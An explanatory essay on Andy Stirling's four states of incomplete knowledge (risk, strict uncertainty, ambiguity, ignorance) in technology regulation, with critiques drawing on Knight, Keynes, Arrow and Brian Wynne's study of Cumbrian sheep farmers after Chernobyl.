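# Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance in precautionary governance

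## What are risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance?

Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance are different states of incomplete knowledge. Researchers who study technology policy use the terms to describe what a government does and does not know when it makes decisions about a new chemical, medicine, food or machine. Under risk, officials know what harm a product can do and how often it will occur. Under uncertainty, they know the harm but not how often it will occur. Under ambiguity, people disagree about whether an effect is a harm. Under ignorance, the product has an effect that nobody has thought of. Andy Stirling, a professor at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit, sets out the four states in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016) and criticizes regulators for handling all of them with tools that suit only risk.

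Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. Governments have been writing versions of this rule into treaties and statutes since the 1980s, often against strong resistance from industry. Its scope depends on whether "lack of certainty" covers only doubtful probabilities or also harms that no one has identified.

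### The formula and its two inputs

Risk assessment is the regulatory procedure that lists the harms a product could do and estimates how likely and how large each one is. In its standard form the assessor multiplies the probability of each harm by its size and adds up the results:

R = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + … + (pₙ × hₙ)

Here n is the number of harms on the list, h is the size of each harm in some common unit (deaths, money, days of illness) and p is its probability. The total, R, is the average harm to expect over many repetitions. Stirling, Leach and colleagues (2007), in *Empowering Designs*, call such methods "reductive-aggregative", because the analyst breaks a complicated situation into a few separate elements and then recombines them by a fixed rule. The benefit is a single number that a minister can compare with the number for a rival product or with a legal limit.

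To get that number, the assessor needs a list of outcomes, with a size and a probability for each. The assessor cannot tell from the total whether the list is complete or its figures are right. A harm that nobody has listed adds zero to the total, the same as a harm that scientists have studied and ruled out.

### The matrix

Stirling's scheme comes from asking, of each input in turn, whether knowledge of it is sound or problematic. That gives four combinations. The Defra Science Advisory Council's *Communicating Risk* (2017), a report for the British environment ministry, reprints the matrix with examples in every cell, some of which appear here:

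| | Knowledge of outcomes is sound | Knowledge of outcomes is problematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of probabilities is sound** | **Risk:** transport safety, known epidemics, floods under normal conditions | **Ambiguity:** disagreements between specialists, questions of ethics and equity, comparisons of apples with oranges |
| **Knowledge of probabilities is problematic** | **Strict uncertainty:** floods under climate change, unassessed carcinogens, new variants of human pathogens | **Ignorance:** unanticipated effects, new chemistry such as CFCs, new mechanisms such as endocrine disruption |

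CFCs are chlorofluorocarbons, the coolants and spray-can gases that turned out to damage the ozone layer. Endocrine disruption is interference with the body's hormones.

**Risk** is the state in which assessors know the possible outcomes and have a sound basis for giving each a probability. A European roulette wheel, for example, has 37 pockets, so anyone can calculate the average loss from betting on red. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), David Gee gives asbestos from 1930 onwards as a regulatory example. He argues that by then the damage and its likelihood were known well enough for action against the dust to count as prevention rather than precaution. Even when the probabilities are known, deciding how much harm is acceptable, and to whom, requires value judgements.

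Under **strict uncertainty**, assessors can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to them. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes made this distinction about a century ago, and the word "strict" separates it from the looser everyday sense of "uncertainty". Suppose a friend wants a loan to open the first restaurant in a remote village. It may thrive, barely survive or close. A bank could quote the failure rate of restaurants in general, but it is unclear whether that rate is a useful guide to this village. The same hazard can also move from one cell to another. Centuries of river records are a good basis for estimating a flood's probability as long as the climate stays the same, but a much poorer one when it changes. Gee's regulatory example is antibiotics in animal feed. From 1965 scientists thought it likely that the practice would breed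 resistance in human infections, but they could not say how probable that was. The European Union banned antibiotic growth promoters in 1999.

Analysts may write down a probability anyway. Stirling's blog post *Politics in the language of uncertainty* gives the example of models that nuclear regulators relied on for many years, which suggested that a given reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in 1,000,000 years. After one meltdown at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011, Stirling puts the observed rate at more than once in 4,000 reactor-years. With about 400 reactors in the world, that means a major release roughly every ten years. The comparison is crude, since one tsunami set off all three Fukushima meltdowns, and counting them as a single event halves the observed rate. Even then, the models were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. Meltdowns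 were already a recognised possibility, but the probability assigned to them was far too low.

**Ambiguity** is the state in which people disagree about which outcomes matter, or how to describe and value them, even where the likelihoods are clear. Two sisters who inherit a house may know to the last euro what it will fetch and still differ over whether selling it is a gain or a loss. Among regulators, Gee's case is the invasive species that some people welcome and others want gone. In the formula the trouble sits in h, because someone must choose the unit and fix the exchange rate between, say, a sick child and a dead lake. More data need not settle such a dispute: as Stirling observes, people can go on disagreeing about outcomes that have already happened. (Economists use "ambiguity" for something else, namely unknown probabilities.)

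**Ignorance** is the state in which some of the possible outcomes are unknown, so nobody can give them individual probabilities. These outcomes are popularly called "unknown unknowns". A couple buying a flat may pay a surveyor to look for damp, bad wiring and a sagging roof, then fall ill years later from a glue in the floor that no surveyor of the time had reason to test. Their illness is a surprise, meaning an outcome that was not on the list when they decided to buy. Gee's regulatory examples include mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in the years before 1959. Gee's table for the European Environment Agency describes ignorance as unknown impacts and *therefore* unknown probabilities, which is why the matrix has no cell for an unimagined outcome with a known likelihood.

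In that table, Gee also classifies the rate at which the Greenland ice sheet was melting before 2007 as a case of ignorance. But scientists had long known that ice sheets melt and were wrong only about the speed, so the case belongs with strict uncertainty or plain error. Writers can easily confuse a familiar outcome of unexpected size with an outcome that nobody had imagined, and those who do will see ignorance in almost every case.

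### One chemical in four states

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A company asks for permission to sell a degreasing fluid, Solvent K, to factories that employ 10,000 people. Long experience with similar fluids gives the regulator three harms and a rate for each, per worker and per year:

| Harm | Probability | Working days lost per case | Expected days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
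| Skin burn | 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Lung irritation | 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 0.04 |
| Severe poisoning | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The total is 0.10 days per worker, or 1,000 days a year across the workforce. This is a case of risk. If better ventilation halved all three probabilities, it would save 500 working days a year, and the regulator could compare that saving with the price of the ventilation.

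Then a laboratory reports liver tumours in rats that received very large doses. The regulator adds liver cancer in workers to the list, at 5,000 lost days a case. Its probability depends on how the results for large doses in rats are extrapolated to small doses in people. If the probability falls in proportion to the dose, it might be 1 in 10,000 per worker per year, which adds 0.5 lost days per worker and brings the yearly total to 6,000. If there is a threshold below which the fluid does nothing, the total stays at 1,000. Toxicologists can defend either assumption, and the tests cannot establish which is correct. The regulator is now in strict uncertainty. It can report a range from 1,000 to 6,000 lost days a year, but has no grounds for picking a figure within it.

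The factories also discharge into a river, and nobody disputes that the fluid is almost certain to kill the waterweed for several kilometres. Boat owners welcome this because the weed fouls their propellers, while naturalists regard the weed as habitat that the river's wildlife depends on. They disagree about whether losing the weed is a harm or a benefit, and neither side can say how many lost working days a kilometre of weed is worth. So the regulator faces ambiguity as well.

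Twenty years after approval, vets notice that calves on farms downstream fail to grow. The solvent had broken down into a second substance, which floods carried onto the pastures, and the cows that grazed there passed the damage on to their young. The tests were meant to protect factory workers, so nobody had looked at cattle or their calves. The regulator was ignorant of this harm and could not have put a number on it in the file. Sharper estimates for burns and poisonings would not have helped, and neither would the range of 1,000 to 6,000, because they covered only the harms on the list.

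When Solvent K was approved, it was in all four states at once with respect to different effects, which is normal. Stirling and colleagues say the states are neither discrete nor mutually exclusive. By Gee's dates, for example, asbestos between 1930 and 1959 was a matter of risk for some of its effects and of ignorance for mesothelioma. Stirling therefore offers the matrix as an aid to thinking rather than a taxonomy with one box for each technology. It is meant to stop assessors from ignoring everything outside the top left cell. Stirling is not attached to the labels, which other writers use differently, and calls the whole field "incertitude" because people so often say "uncertainty" when they mean a calculated risk.

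This loose reading makes the matrix harder to use for explaining disasters. If one substance can be in several states at once, the explanation "it came from ignorance" is incomplete until the speaker adds who was ignorant of which effect, and when.

### Precaution and the late lessons

According to Stirling, more states, including the United States, have accepted Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) than any other version of the precautionary principle. The principle commits states to a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The rule is weaker than its reputation because it removes only one excuse for delay and leaves open which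 measures to take and how much evidence of a threat is enough.

Stirling finds four features in Principle 15. Precaution applies only when serious or irreversible harm is possible and there is scientific doubt. It favours values such as health and the environment over the interests of a firm or an industry. It requires officials to reason more carefully about what to do, which may lead to labels, monitoring or liability rules as easily as to a ban. And it applies equally to every option, including doing nothing. The first two features are plain in the text. The fourth is harder to find, since Principle 15 mentions only measures to prevent degradation and not the harm those measures might do.

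Principle 15 also refers to "threats", which suggests that someone can already identify the harm. Gee's broader working definition for the European Environment Agency justifies action under scientific complexity, uncertainty and ignorance, provided the evidence is strong enough for the case at hand and officials weigh the pros and cons of both action and inaction.

The European Environment Agency, a European Union body, worked out that definition during a decade of discussion that followed the first of its two large collections of case histories. For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), specialists traced hazards such as asbestos, PCBs and BSE (mad cow disease) to establish when the first credible warning came, what regulators did or failed to do, what the consequences were, and what others could learn. Stirling and the sociologist Brian Wynne were among its editors. Its 14 case studies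 mostly covered harm that regulators had failed to stop. One aim of the second *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) was to examine the opposite mistake, regulation against hazards that proved unreal. It also added histories of leaded petrol, mercury and DDT, and chapters on newer technologies. By Gee's count, five of the 34 case studies in the two volumes describe precautionary action. The collection describes in detail how warnings fail, but it is a poor guide to how often they fail because the editors chose cases for what they could teach.

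The first of the twelve lessons that close the 2001 volume is that governments should acknowledge and respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk. Every activity in the case studies had gone through some formal or informal risk assessment. But according to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, people had neglected the "virtual certainty" that any such assessment would leave some factors out. The chapter does not define ambiguity, which appears in Gee's 2013 table.

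People can be ignorant of a particular outcome and still have "virtual certainty" that the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. When Solvent K was approved, nobody could have given a probability to what happened to the calves downstream, but someone with long experience of chemicals could have said that the list was almost surely missing something. The same is true of every product a regulator will ever see, of the substitutes, and of a decision to leave things as they are, and it gives no indication of whether the missing outcome is trivial or catastrophic.

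The editors recommend humility about the available science and appraisals that draw on more disciplines, and they reject blanket opposition to innovation. They also argue that some properties of a substance can serve as warnings before anyone knows what the harm might be. CFCs and PCBs were artificial, new, long-lasting in the environment and widely dispersed. The editors argue that these properties alone were enough to deduce that any problem would take many years to go away. The European Environment Agency distinguishes societal ignorance, where nobody has the relevant knowledge, from institutional ignorance, where the knowledge exists but does not reach the people who decide. Better communication can fix institutional ignorance. The chapter's response to societal ignorance is to recommend doing research and keeping technologies diverse and flexible enough to cope with bad surprises.

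Stirling more boldly claims that nobody had the inputs for a risk assessment of ozone depletion, BSE or endocrine-disrupting chemicals, some of the best-known environmental and health problems of recent decades, because the mechanisms and outcomes were themselves unexpected. On this view, these problems did not arise merely because someone had underestimated the probability or size of a harm.

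## Where do the four categories come from, and how well do they hold up?

The oldest of these distinctions, between risk and uncertainty, comes from an attempt to explain business profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and called the rest "uncertainty". Champagne makers lose a fairly steady share of their bottles to bursting, so they add the loss to the price. Insurers make the cost of house fires predictable by pooling thousands of owners. Every competitor can calculate such costs, so they cannot explain why one firm prospers and another fails. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no large group of similar cases to count.

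In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight's manufacturer estimates the chance of success and then how far to trust that estimate, but has no record of similar cases against which to check either figure. Since nothing is wholly unique, Knight called the difference between counted and estimated probabilities "a matter of degree only". Someone facing a single decision in isolation will treat the two alike.

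Later writers disagree about whether Knight's uncertainty requires a complete list of outcomes. Oehmen and Kwakkel (2022), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Ignorance in Engineering Systems Design*, say it also covers unknown consequences. Ha-Duong (2012), in *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments*, takes it to mean a known list with imprecise probabilities, and Stirling uses the term the same way. That version owes at least as much to 1950s decision theorists as to Knight, whose test was whether similar cases exist. Knight did mention events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement, but only for completeness, at the end of a list of other factors.

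In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes argued that many probabilities have no numerical value. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure almost anything, but Keynes denied that this showed they could put a number on every probability. In a passage that Ha-Duong quotes, he replied that a premium only has to exceed the probable risk. The premium therefore gives only an upper limit on the risk.

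Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, applied the idea to investors. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain. But about the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years, he wrote, "We simply do not know." Investors must act anyway, so they behave as if they could apply the risk assessor's formula to their gains and losses. They also largely ignore future changes whose nature they don't know. Stirling (2003), in *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal*, makes much the same complaint about regulators, borrowing the phrase "pretence at knowledge" from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

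Knight and Keynes were mainly concerned with cases where people lack probabilities for the outcomes. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) considered cases where people do not know what the outcomes might be. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called such choices "decisions under ignorance" and recommended options that people can later correct. Stirling cites the economist Brian Loasby, the psychologist Michael Smithson and a 1992 typology by Brian Wynne for the concept of ignorance.

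Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz added conflicts over values in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), which describes problems in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They argued that the people affected by such problems should help to review the evidence alongside scientists.

Several of these ideas came together in a project for the European Commission. Stirling and four others wrote its report, *On science and Precaution in the Management of Technological Risk* (Renn, Klinke and colleagues, 1999). The European Environment Agency credits the project with the initial framing of the lessons in its 2001 volume, but the agency's box of definitions names only risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Ambiguity comes from Stirling's fuller scheme, which was already in print. *Ciencia precaucion y evaluacion de riesgos*, a Spanish-language chapter, traces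 the four combinations to his 1999 work.

The agency's editors had treated value conflict as present in every state of knowledge, whereas Stirling made it a separate state. The editors wrote that judgements are "laden with subjective assumptions and values" even under risk, and that no credible method can reduce the pros and cons of a decision to a single figure.

### Arrow's theorem and the problem of adding up values

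Stirling argues that no analysis, however good, can remove ambiguity, and rests part of the case on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The problem is easiest to see with three people. Suppose a committee must decide what factories may do with waste water containing Solvent K, the invented degreasing fluid. It can allow free discharge, require filters or ban the fluid. The members rank the options like this:

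| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory owner | Free discharge | Filters | Ban |
| Naturalist | Filters | Ban | Free discharge |
| Waste manager | Ban | Free discharge | Filters |

All three rankings are reasonable. The naturalist fears that a ban would send factories back to an older fluid that also does some harm. The waste manager dislikes filters because they produce a toxic sludge that someone has to bury.

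If the committee votes on two options at a time, free discharge beats filters by two votes to one, filters beat a ban by two to one, and a ban beats free discharge by two to one. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, even though each member's are consistent. A chair who puts two options to a vote, and then the winner against the third, can produce any result by choosing the order.

Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Take at least three options and at least two people, and look for a rule that turns any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. The rule should meet two conditions:

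- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

The only rules that satisfy all this make one member a dictator, whose preferences become the group's whatever the others think.

Stirling concludes that a single "science-based" answer to a regulatory question is a contradiction in terms, because different groups rank harms differently and no method can definitively combine their rankings. This argument relies on Arrow's impossibility theorem, but the theorem's conditions often do not match what an expert panel does.

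First, Arrow showed that every rule fails for some set of rankings, but a regulator may not face that set. If the waste manager preferred filters to free discharge, all three members' views would fit on a scale from lax to strict. Filters would then beat both alternatives, so there would be no circle.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. A risk assessor who counts lost working days or money uses more than rankings, and the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that consistent rules are possible once one person's gains can be compared with another's. Stirling answers that there is no effective way to compare how strongly different people feel. His argument depends more on that claim than on the theorem. Governments make such comparisons whenever they set taxes or decide which patients to treat first, but they cannot prove that their weights are the only rational ones.

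Finally, Arrow's theorem is about combining preferences. Two toxicologists who give different estimates of how many workers will develop liver cancer disagree about a fact, and at least one of them is wrong. Combining their estimates is difficult for other reasons, but the theorem does not show that it is impossible.

So someone has to choose the weights, because arithmetic can't determine them. Some appraisals are still better than others. Stirling says that no set of values or framings is necessarily more rational or better informed than another, but limits this to views within the bounds of the available information. An appraisal of Solvent K that leaves out the river is less well informed than one that includes it, regardless of how much anyone values waterweed.

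Stirling also has evidence that does not depend on the theorem. He reproduces a chart from Sundqvist and Söderholm that collects 63 studies of the environmental and health costs of eight ways of generating electricity. Individual studies often give very precise figures in cents per kilowatt-hour, yet the results for any one technology vary by several orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlap so much that even the ranking of the eight is unclear. This is good evidence against trusting any single study, but weaker evidence of ambiguity in particular, because studies can differ over how much pollution a power station emits as well as over how to value a death.

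### Rival schemes

*Defining Uncertainty* (2003), by Warren Walker and colleagues, divides up incomplete knowledge differently, using a scale meant for people who build computer models for policy. The scale runs from statistical uncertainty, where probabilities are available, through scenario uncertainty, where only a range of possible futures is known, to recognised ignorance and finally total ignorance. It measures how much people know, so it does not include disagreements about values.

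Oehmen and Kwakkel use a similar scale with three levels (risk, uncertainty and ignorance) but also consider whether the people involved agree on their core values. Each of the six combinations has its own methods. They suggest planning for several scenarios when there is uncertainty but people agree on values. They reserve the precautionary principle for ignorance with value conflict, a much narrower role than Stirling gives it.

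*A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), by Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, sorts hazards, rather than states of knowledge, into six classes named after figures from Greek myth. "Damocles" covers very large but very unlikely disasters, such as the failure of a big dam. "Pandora" covers hazards that are widespread, persistent and hard to reverse, such as long-lived organic pollutants. A regulator can notice that a chemical is persistent before knowing what harm it does, so the Pandora class is more useful than the label "ignorance" when deciding whether to approve it. Klinke and Renn had written the 1999 report with Stirling, so the overlap between their scheme and his is not independent support for either.

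The best-known scheme comes from Donald Rumsfeld, who as US defence secretary distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns at a press briefing in February 2002. It is cruder than Stirling's because risk and strict uncertainty both count as known unknowns. A roulette player and an investor wondering about war both know that they don't know what will happen.

Rumsfeld left out a fourth combination, "unknown knowns". The philosopher Slavoj Žižek later used the phrase for beliefs people hold without admitting it. When applied to regulators, the phrase fits what the European Environment Agency calls institutional ignorance. Because the axes of Stirling's matrix describe whether knowledge is sound and not who has it, the matrix has no cell for this, which is a serious gap in a tool for explaining regulatory failures.

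### Two problems in one column

Stirling's matrix treats knowledge of outcomes and knowledge of probabilities as separate. But nobody can estimate the probability of an outcome that nobody has thought of, such as the stunted calves downstream of the Solvent K factories. If "problematic" knowledge of outcomes means that nobody has thought of them, the top right cell must be empty.

Stirling puts ambiguity in that cell, defining it as cases where people can describe an outcome but disagree about its value. This definition fits the top row of the matrix but causes a problem in the bottom row. Suppose nobody knew whether Solvent K would kill the waterweed, and the boat owners and naturalists disagreed about whether losing the weed would be a harm. Knowledge of both the outcome and its probability would be problematic, so the case would count as ignorance in the matrix, even though everyone involved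 could name the outcome.

Stirling avoids this result by adding a third condition for ignorance. Besides ambiguity and uncertainty, there must be a chance that nobody knows some of the relevant factors. This condition does not follow from the two axes. In the later blog post, Stirling also separates difficulty interpreting and prioritising possibilities from difficulty conceiving of them. The right-hand column therefore covers both disagreement about possibilities and failure to imagine them, which call for different remedies. Oehmen and Kwakkel's grid handles this better, because the dispute over the weed becomes strict uncertainty with value conflict, while the calves remain a case of ignorance.

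The ambiguity category has confused even sympathetic readers. Renn's (2003) *Review of "The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal"* calls Stirling's argument academically convincing, but summarises ambiguity as a known probability with an unclear extent of damage. That could mean either that people value the damage differently or that nobody knows how bad it will be, which is a form of strict uncertainty.

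The borders between the states are also gradual. Ha-Duong describes a bag of 100 marbles, of which between 30 and 50 are black. Someone drawing a marble knows more about the chance of getting a black one than under strict uncertainty, but less than under risk. The philosopher Dominic Roser goes further and denies that the border matters in practice. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, he holds that policymakers should use the best probabilities they have, even poor ones.

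Ignorance comes in degrees too, because whether an outcome is on the list depends on how finely the list describes outcomes. Nobody had written "calves that fail to grow" in the file on Solvent K, but someone might have written "harm to farm animals", and anybody could have written "some unforeseen harm". If the list is vague enough, no outcome is a surprise. Knight noticed similarly that people can always find a group of similar cases from which to get a probability if they are loose enough about what counts as similar.

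Stirling accepts much of this. Stirling presents the matrix as an aid to thinking and calls the four states "ideal-typical", meaning simplified models that real cases only partly match. They are states of knowledge, not conditions of the world, so two observers can correctly place the same chemical in different cells. More research does not always move a case towards risk. According to *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, Stirling stresses that new findings often unsettle what people thought they knew, as the rat tumours did for Solvent K.

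These replies answer the complaint that the states overlap, but they do not resolve the problems with the right-hand column. Categories that overlap can still help people think, but the historical claim that ozone depletion, BSE and endocrine disruption came from ignorance needs a way of telling ignorance from strict uncertainty. One workable test is whether anyone at the time had described the harm closely enough for others to know what to look for. For example, a warning of "harm to farm animals" would have given a vet a reason to examine the herds near the Solvent K factories, but nobody could have known where to start from a warning of "some unforeseen harm".

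## What does Brian Wynne add with indeterminacy and socially produced ignorance?

An outcome can be missing from a regulator's list because nobody has discovered it yet, or because it depends on things people have not yet decided to do. Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, calls that dependence indeterminacy. In *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, Wynne (1992) listed it alongside risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Those three terms mean much the same as Stirling's risk, strict uncertainty and ignorance.

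In the conference slides *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, Wynne (2019) uses "indeterminacy" to describe both events in situations too complex for anyone to control or predict and scientists' use of knowledge far outside the limited conditions in which they gained it. Extrapolating too far is an ordinary scientific mistake that better data can correct. The new idea is that some outcomes depend on choices people have not yet made, which no measurement taken today can reveal.

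Funtowicz and Ravetz had drawn a scale from small uncertainties to large ones, but Wynne saw the four states as layers, all present at once. He argued that ignorance matters more as people stake more on their knowledge being right. For example, the figure of 1 in 1,000 for lung irritation from Solvent K is a calculated risk, but it also rests on a guess that the fluid resembles older ones, on the hope that nobody has missed anything, and on factories running their fans. Gaps in that knowledge hardly matter while a laboratory uses one bottle, but they matter a great deal once 10,000 people work with the fluid. So research can reduce uncertainty and still leave a country more exposed to ignorance, if the better figures lead it to use the product more widely.

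In the 2019 slides, Wynne adds that nobody can measure ignorance, but that some conditions make it worse, such as a rush to sell products based on immature science. But the layers, like Stirling's overlapping states, make "ignorance" alone a poor explanation of any particular disaster.

### Safe if everyone follows the rules

In the late 1970s the British government's advisory committee on pesticides reviewed the evidence on the weedkiller 2,4,5-T and concluded that its widespread use could continue. The farm workers' union sent in a large dossier of suspected injuries, which the committee dismissed as unscientific. As Wynne recounts in *Risk Assessment of Technological Systems* (1984), the committee added only later, under pressure, that its finding held only if people made, distributed and used the weedkiller properly. But the workers knew that drums often arrived with their labels defaced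 or missing, and that they could not always refuse to spray when the weather was wrong or the protective gear was broken. Wynne admits that the dossier was circumstantial, so the episode does not prove that 2,4,5-T injured anyone. Still, the committee had relied on controlled laboratory tests to answer the union's question about use on farms.

The effect on the number of cases can be large. Suppose Solvent K irritates the lungs of 1 worker in 1,000 each year where the fans run, and 1 in 50 where they do not. With every fan running, 10,000 workers suffer 10 cases a year. If 1,000 of them work in factories that switch the fans off to save electricity, those workers suffer 20 cases and the other 9,000 suffer 9, for a total of 29.

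An assessor can sometimes deal with this by estimating how often people break the rules and putting that in the formula. But the share of factories with their fans off depends on inspections and electricity prices, so it is not fixed like the fluid's boiling point. It also depends partly on the assessment itself, since a manager who reads that the fluid is safe has less reason to pay for ventilation. Indeterminacy is close to strict uncertainty here, because the possible outcomes are known. The practical difference is that more toxicology will not settle the matter, whereas a regulator can change the answer by sending inspectors or by requiring machines that stop when the fan stops.

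Wynne found the same kind of assumption in a dispute over a gas pipeline from Arctic Canada. Some analysts counted only the damage from building in winter, when the tundra is frozen, because the rules allowed construction only then. Others expected deadlines and huge investments to push the work into summer. No company ever built the pipeline, so nobody found out who was right.

Such assumptions can even determine what is assessed. At the 1977 public inquiry into a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Windscale, in Cumbria, the chairman considered only the risks of that plant. Objectors also included the risks of the fast breeder reactors and plutonium trade that they expected to follow. Wynne argues that each side's choice of scope was reasonable given its position, because officials could expect a say in the later decisions and objectors could not.

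Wynne also reports a comparison of 15 risk analyses for liquefied gas terminals in four countries. Three concerned the same site in California, and their estimates of the chance of an accident killing at least ten people differed by a factor of 10,000. None of the 15 considered sabotage. Analysts disagreed about how gas spreads and ignites as well as about what to include, so social assumptions explain only some of the difference between the estimates.

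### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Thunderstorms in early May 1986 washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria and other British uplands. The government said there was no risk to health. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on 13 May the agriculture ministry found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against a limit of 1,000. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks.

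The three weeks came from simple arithmetic. A lamb loses about half its caesium every 12 days, so a starting level C₀ falls after t days to:

C(t) = C₀ × (½)^(t/12)

After 21 days about 30 per cent remains. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels drops to about 450, and even one that started at 3,300 would pass.

The calculation holds only if the lambs stop eating caesium. Scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium and leave the new grass clean. But Wynne explains in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that their evidence came from alkaline clay soils, while the hills have acid peat. Caesium stays mobile in peat, so roots take it up and the lambs eat it again. Researchers had studied erosion in peaty soil and how deep substances sink into it, but not its chemistry. *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident* confirms that the ministry's advice was based on evidence from lowland farm soils rich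 in clay and low in organic matter.

On 24 July the ministry made the ban indefinite. The restrictions had covered more than four million sheep across the United Kingdom, about a fifth of the national flock. By 1990 officials had freed roughly 90 per cent of the restricted farms in England and Wales, but the Food Standards Agency did not lift the last controls until 1 June 2012, 26 years after the start of a ban that was meant to last three weeks. The government did learn that soil type mattered. When a landowners' report cited an American study of caesium in silt loam, ministers objected that the study's conditions were not relevant to upland peat, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament.

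Wynne and two colleagues interviewed more than 50 people, including farmers and their wives, officials and scientists. The farmers knew about sheep, though they had no special knowledge of caesium. Officials told them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but hill farms have very little of it, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by fencing sheep in on treated plots. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition and spoil the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists quietly abandoned it for that reason. The published results record weight loss, but Wynne concedes in a note that they suggest the bentonite itself may have caused it. Two of the European Environment Agency's twelve lessons later addressed real-world conditions and local knowledge, but this is hardly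 independent support because Wynne was one of the editors.

Anyone could have foreseen that lamb might stay over the limit, but the forecasters did not know about the chemistry of peat that made this likely. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known and had warned the government, so the ignorance may have been institutional. However, they made this claim after the event, and Wynne calls the question "extremely complex".

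The indeterminacy lay in how people responded to the caesium. From August 1986 farmers could sell lambs that failed the test if they marked them with paint, but nobody could slaughter a marked lamb until it passed. Prices for marked sheep collapsed, and lowland farmers bought them cheaply, waited for the caesium to fall and made large profits. Hill farmers who followed official advice to keep their lambs lost compensation because they had not sold in time. Nobody could have predicted from measurements of soil or meat who would lose money, because that depended on rules that officials were still writing.

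Even the 26 years of restrictions partly reflect the choice of what to measure. The limit of 1,000 becquerels applied to each kilogram of meat, regardless of how much people ate. In 2010 and 2011 the Food Standards Agency instead estimated the yearly radiation dose to people who ate a lot of this lamb. Nisbet gives the highest figure as 0.21 millisieverts, well below the reference level of 1, and the restrictions ended. An earlier switch to estimating doses might have freed some farms sooner, even with the same amount of caesium in the peat.

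Many farmers also suspected that the caesium had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, which includes Windscale, where a reactor caught fire in 1957. Scientists said a test based on the ratio of two forms of caesium ruled this out. Caesium-134 halves about every two years and caesium-137 every 30, so old caesium contains little caesium-134. Caesium from Chernobyl had about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, while the ratio in caesium from Sellafield was about ten to one. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium was from Chernobyl.

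The test could have revealed this. Suppose a sample contains 100 units of caesium-137 and 25 of caesium-134. If all the caesium-134 came from Chernobyl, so did 50 units of the caesium-137, and the other 50 are older. But someone had to ask how much came from each source, instead of whether Chernobyl was to blame. The farmers were only partly right, because the older caesium came from weapons tests as well as the 1957 fire.

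### What the public makes of experts' ignorance

Officials often justify sounding certain by saying that doubt would frighten people. Wynne replies that people deal with unexpected trouble every day without panicking. In his account, they lose trust when institutions deny their own ignorance. A Cumbrian farmers' representative told Wynne's team, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

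The 2019 slides include an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001. A government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that advised on releasing genetically modified organisms whether people could reasonably worry about unknown unknowns. The chair asked which ones. When told that nobody could specify them in advance, the chair refused even to add a warning to the committee's advice, because scientists could not work from "imaginings from some fevered brow". The commission had asked only for a statement of what the advice might leave out. The chair was partly right, though, because an inspector can't tell where to look from a warning that names no hazard.

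The fullest evidence from outside Cumbria also concerns genetically modified crops. For *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), Claire Marris, Wynne and colleagues ran 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants took it for granted that a new technology would have unforeseen effects, and they did not demand zero risk. They wanted to know who would be responsible for those effects and whether the authorities would admit what they did not know. Focus groups are good for learning how people reason, but these cannot establish that unacknowledged ignorance worries people *more* than stated risks, because focus groups do not yield percentages for a population and one of the researchers had proposed the hypothesis years earlier. Establishing it would take a survey that asked the same representative sample about both.

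In five experiments, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues showed 5,780 people figures such as unemployment totals, with or without a statement of uncertainty (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, which counts against the fear that admitting uncertainty causes panic. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. This is a problem for Wynne, because an admission of ignorance can hardly avoid being vague.

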